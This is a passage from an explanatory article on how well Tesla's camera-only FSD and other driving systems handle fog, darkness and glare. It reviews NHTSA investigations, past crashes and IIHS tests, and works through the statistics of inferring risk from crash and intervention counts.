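This is close to the experiment needed to settle the dispute, because Tesla has given a camera-only system much broader pretraining. But the notes don't break down the result by visibility, define a critical intervention, name the version used for comparison or give the number of miles. Tesla's announcement describes the same gain as 25 times better handling of "safety critical cases", which could mean that Tesla measured it on selected recordings rather than on the road.

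A 25-fold improvement overall is compatible with no improvement in fog. It leaves 4% of the original interventions. If s is the share that originally happened in poor visibility, those interventions must have fallen by at least

1 − 0.04 / s

as long as s is above 4% and the amount of driving in each condition stays the same. If 10% of the interventions happened in poor visibility, they must have fallen by at least 60%. If the share was 4% or less, all of them could still be happening, and the total could have fallen 25-fold anyway.

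Pretraining on internet videos should help somewhat, because they show far more kinds of streets, people and weather than a carmaker's labelled recordings do. In its notes, Tesla also credits the pretraining with better "data efficiency". If the network now needs fewer driving examples to learn each situation, it should improve most in rare conditions.

However, internet videos have usually been through an image processor and heavy compression. They can teach a network what a foggy street looks like, but little about how a faint figure appears in the raw sensor values that Tesla says its cars use. In tests by Li and colleagues, raw images helped only when the network had also been pretrained on raw images.

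The notes mention better detection of small animals, which may help with Musk's grey kitten, and more natural speed in bad weather, but give no figures for either.

A fall in crashes or interventions after the release would also be hard to attribute to the encoder. Version 15 monitors drivers less strictly in its faster driving modes. Drivers who pay less attention may intervene less often, so interventions could fall even if the system drove no better. The new display, which shows what the car plans to do, could also change when people intervene.

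Tesla had already added another safety feature in September. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) reports that newer cars can now activate FSD to steer around an imminent collision on a highway if the system has detected no pedestrians or cyclists. In fog, the system could fail to detect someone and steer anyway. Cars with the older Hardware 3 computer don't have the feature, so a comparison of new and old cars would mix the feature's effects with the encoder's.

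The season could also distort the results. A wide release in December would put version 15 on American roads when the nights are longest, so a comparison with summer results could make it look worse than it is.

Tesla could avoid nearly all these problems by running the old and new encoders on the same recordings made in fog, darkness and glare. If the company has done this, it hasn't published the results.

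Tesla's Model Y robotaxis now run 24 hours a day in eight cities, according to Teslarati. If Austin is among them, the 11 p.m. closing time that Musk announced in October no longer applies there. The longer hours suggest that Tesla is more confident about driving in the dark, but they don't measure how well its cars see.

### Crashes and tests with other causes

A self-driving car can crash in the dark even when its sensors work. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car had lidar and radar as well as cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The car was then nearly 100 metres away, travelling at about 70 km/h, and could have stopped in less than 40 metres.

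The software didn't use that time. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also built in a delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and they relied on the human operator, who wasn't watching the road. Better training might have made the classification steadier, but the other faults came from decisions that training doesn't change.

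In April 2023, several driverless Waymo cars stopped on a residential street in San Francisco during dense fog and blocked traffic. The system seems to have recognised, as it should, that it couldn't drive safely, but it stopped the cars in the wrong place. Better perception might have let them continue, but the software could also have pulled them over sooner.

Other cases are less certain. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that FSD didn't slow down for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, so he swerved at the last moment. If his account is right, some light from the crossing or the train reached the car while there was still time to steer away, but the cameras may not have recorded enough to brake in time.

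In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, shortly before midnight and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed this. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene, so darkness alone probably doesn't explain the crash. Glare from the lights or poor recognition of the unusual road layout might have contributed, but investigators haven't established any visual cause.

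Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, Tesla's cabin camera doesn't monitor the driver's attention in poor lighting. Darkness could therefore reduce the car's view of the road while also stopping it from monitoring the driver.

NHTSA does not identify smoke as the condition in any of the crashes it describes, although it asks for detection distances in smoke. This is weak evidence that smoke is harmless, because few people drive through it and those who write crash reports might record it as poor visibility.

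Tests of automatic emergency braking give a better idea of performance in darkness. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. The system reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall but made no measurable difference on unlit roads in the dark. These early systems were in ordinary cars with much smaller networks than a robotaxi uses, and many had radar as well as a camera. Their failure at night therefore doesn't show that today's largest networks would also fail.

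A later test by the institute, published in 2025, suggests that some of these failures aren't caused by a lack of light. Researchers drove three cars at night towards a dummy that wore different clothes in different runs. When the dummy wore reflective strips, it sent much more light back to the camera, but two of the cars braked less reliably for it. The third avoided it almost every time. Extra light should make a person easier to detect, so the likely cause is software that couldn't recognise such a bright pattern as a pedestrian. Suitable training data could correct this kind of failure, which particularly affects road workers and police officers.

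### Why crash counts don't give a risk

To compare the danger of fog with that of clear weather, researchers need to know how far the system drove in each:

crash rate in fog = crashes in fog / miles driven in fog

NHTSA's papers give a rough count of crashes in fog, mixed with those in glare and dust, but not the number of miles driven in fog. Suppose FSD has covered 3 billion miles and crashed five times in fog. If 0.01% of those miles were in fog, it crashed once every 60,000 foggy miles. If the definition of fog includes mist and the share is 1%, it crashed once every 6 million. Five crashes could therefore indicate either a serious defect or a fairly good record.

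A crash that happens in glare may have another cause. NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot found 467 crashes, according to Krisher. If 5% of the driving had taken place in glare, about 23 of those crashes would have happened in glare even if glare had no effect. Investigators can attribute crashes to glare only by examining each one, or by showing that crashes are more frequent in glare than in otherwise similar driving.

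Crash counts are also a poor guide to trends. The Autopilot investigation started with 11 crashes into emergency vehicles and reached 467 as it widened to other crashes. The rise from four to nine crashes in the FSD investigation reflects a longer search for cases, and NHTSA suspects there are more. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

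Even with complete records, small crash counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose FSD had nine crashes in poor visibility one year and three the next, over the same distance in the same conditions. Even if the risk hadn't changed, at least nine of the 12 crashes would fall in the first year about 7% of the time, which would look like a great improvement.

Drivers also complicate the figures. Some may switch FSD off in thick fog, which leaves few miles to measure, perhaps only from less cautious drivers. Others may keep it on and brake whenever it misses something, preventing crashes that the software alone might have had. A supervised system's crash rate measures the driver and the software together, so it can't show how the software would perform in a robotaxi with no driver.

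A driverless fleet would remove that problem, but it would still need a great many miles in fog. If crashes occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in M miles is

e^(−rM)

which falls to 5% when rM is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a system crashes less than once per million miles in thick fog, a company therefore needs about 3 million miles in thick fog without a crash. If thick fog is present during 0.01% of driving, that takes 30 billion miles in total.

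Tesla's fleet might be large enough. In a post that NHTSA quotes, the company claimed that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million a day. At that rate, they would drive 30 billion miles in about five months, although FSD is engaged for only some of them. They would also drive roughly 20,000 miles a day in thick fog, so Tesla should find foggy training footage far more easily than other developers, provided it can identify and label that footage.

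NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars have driven each month since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by whether FSD, a simpler system or the driver was in control. It didn't ask for the mileage in fog, darkness or glare. Tesla could estimate much of that from the time and place of each trip, using weather records for fog and the position of the sun for darkness and glare.
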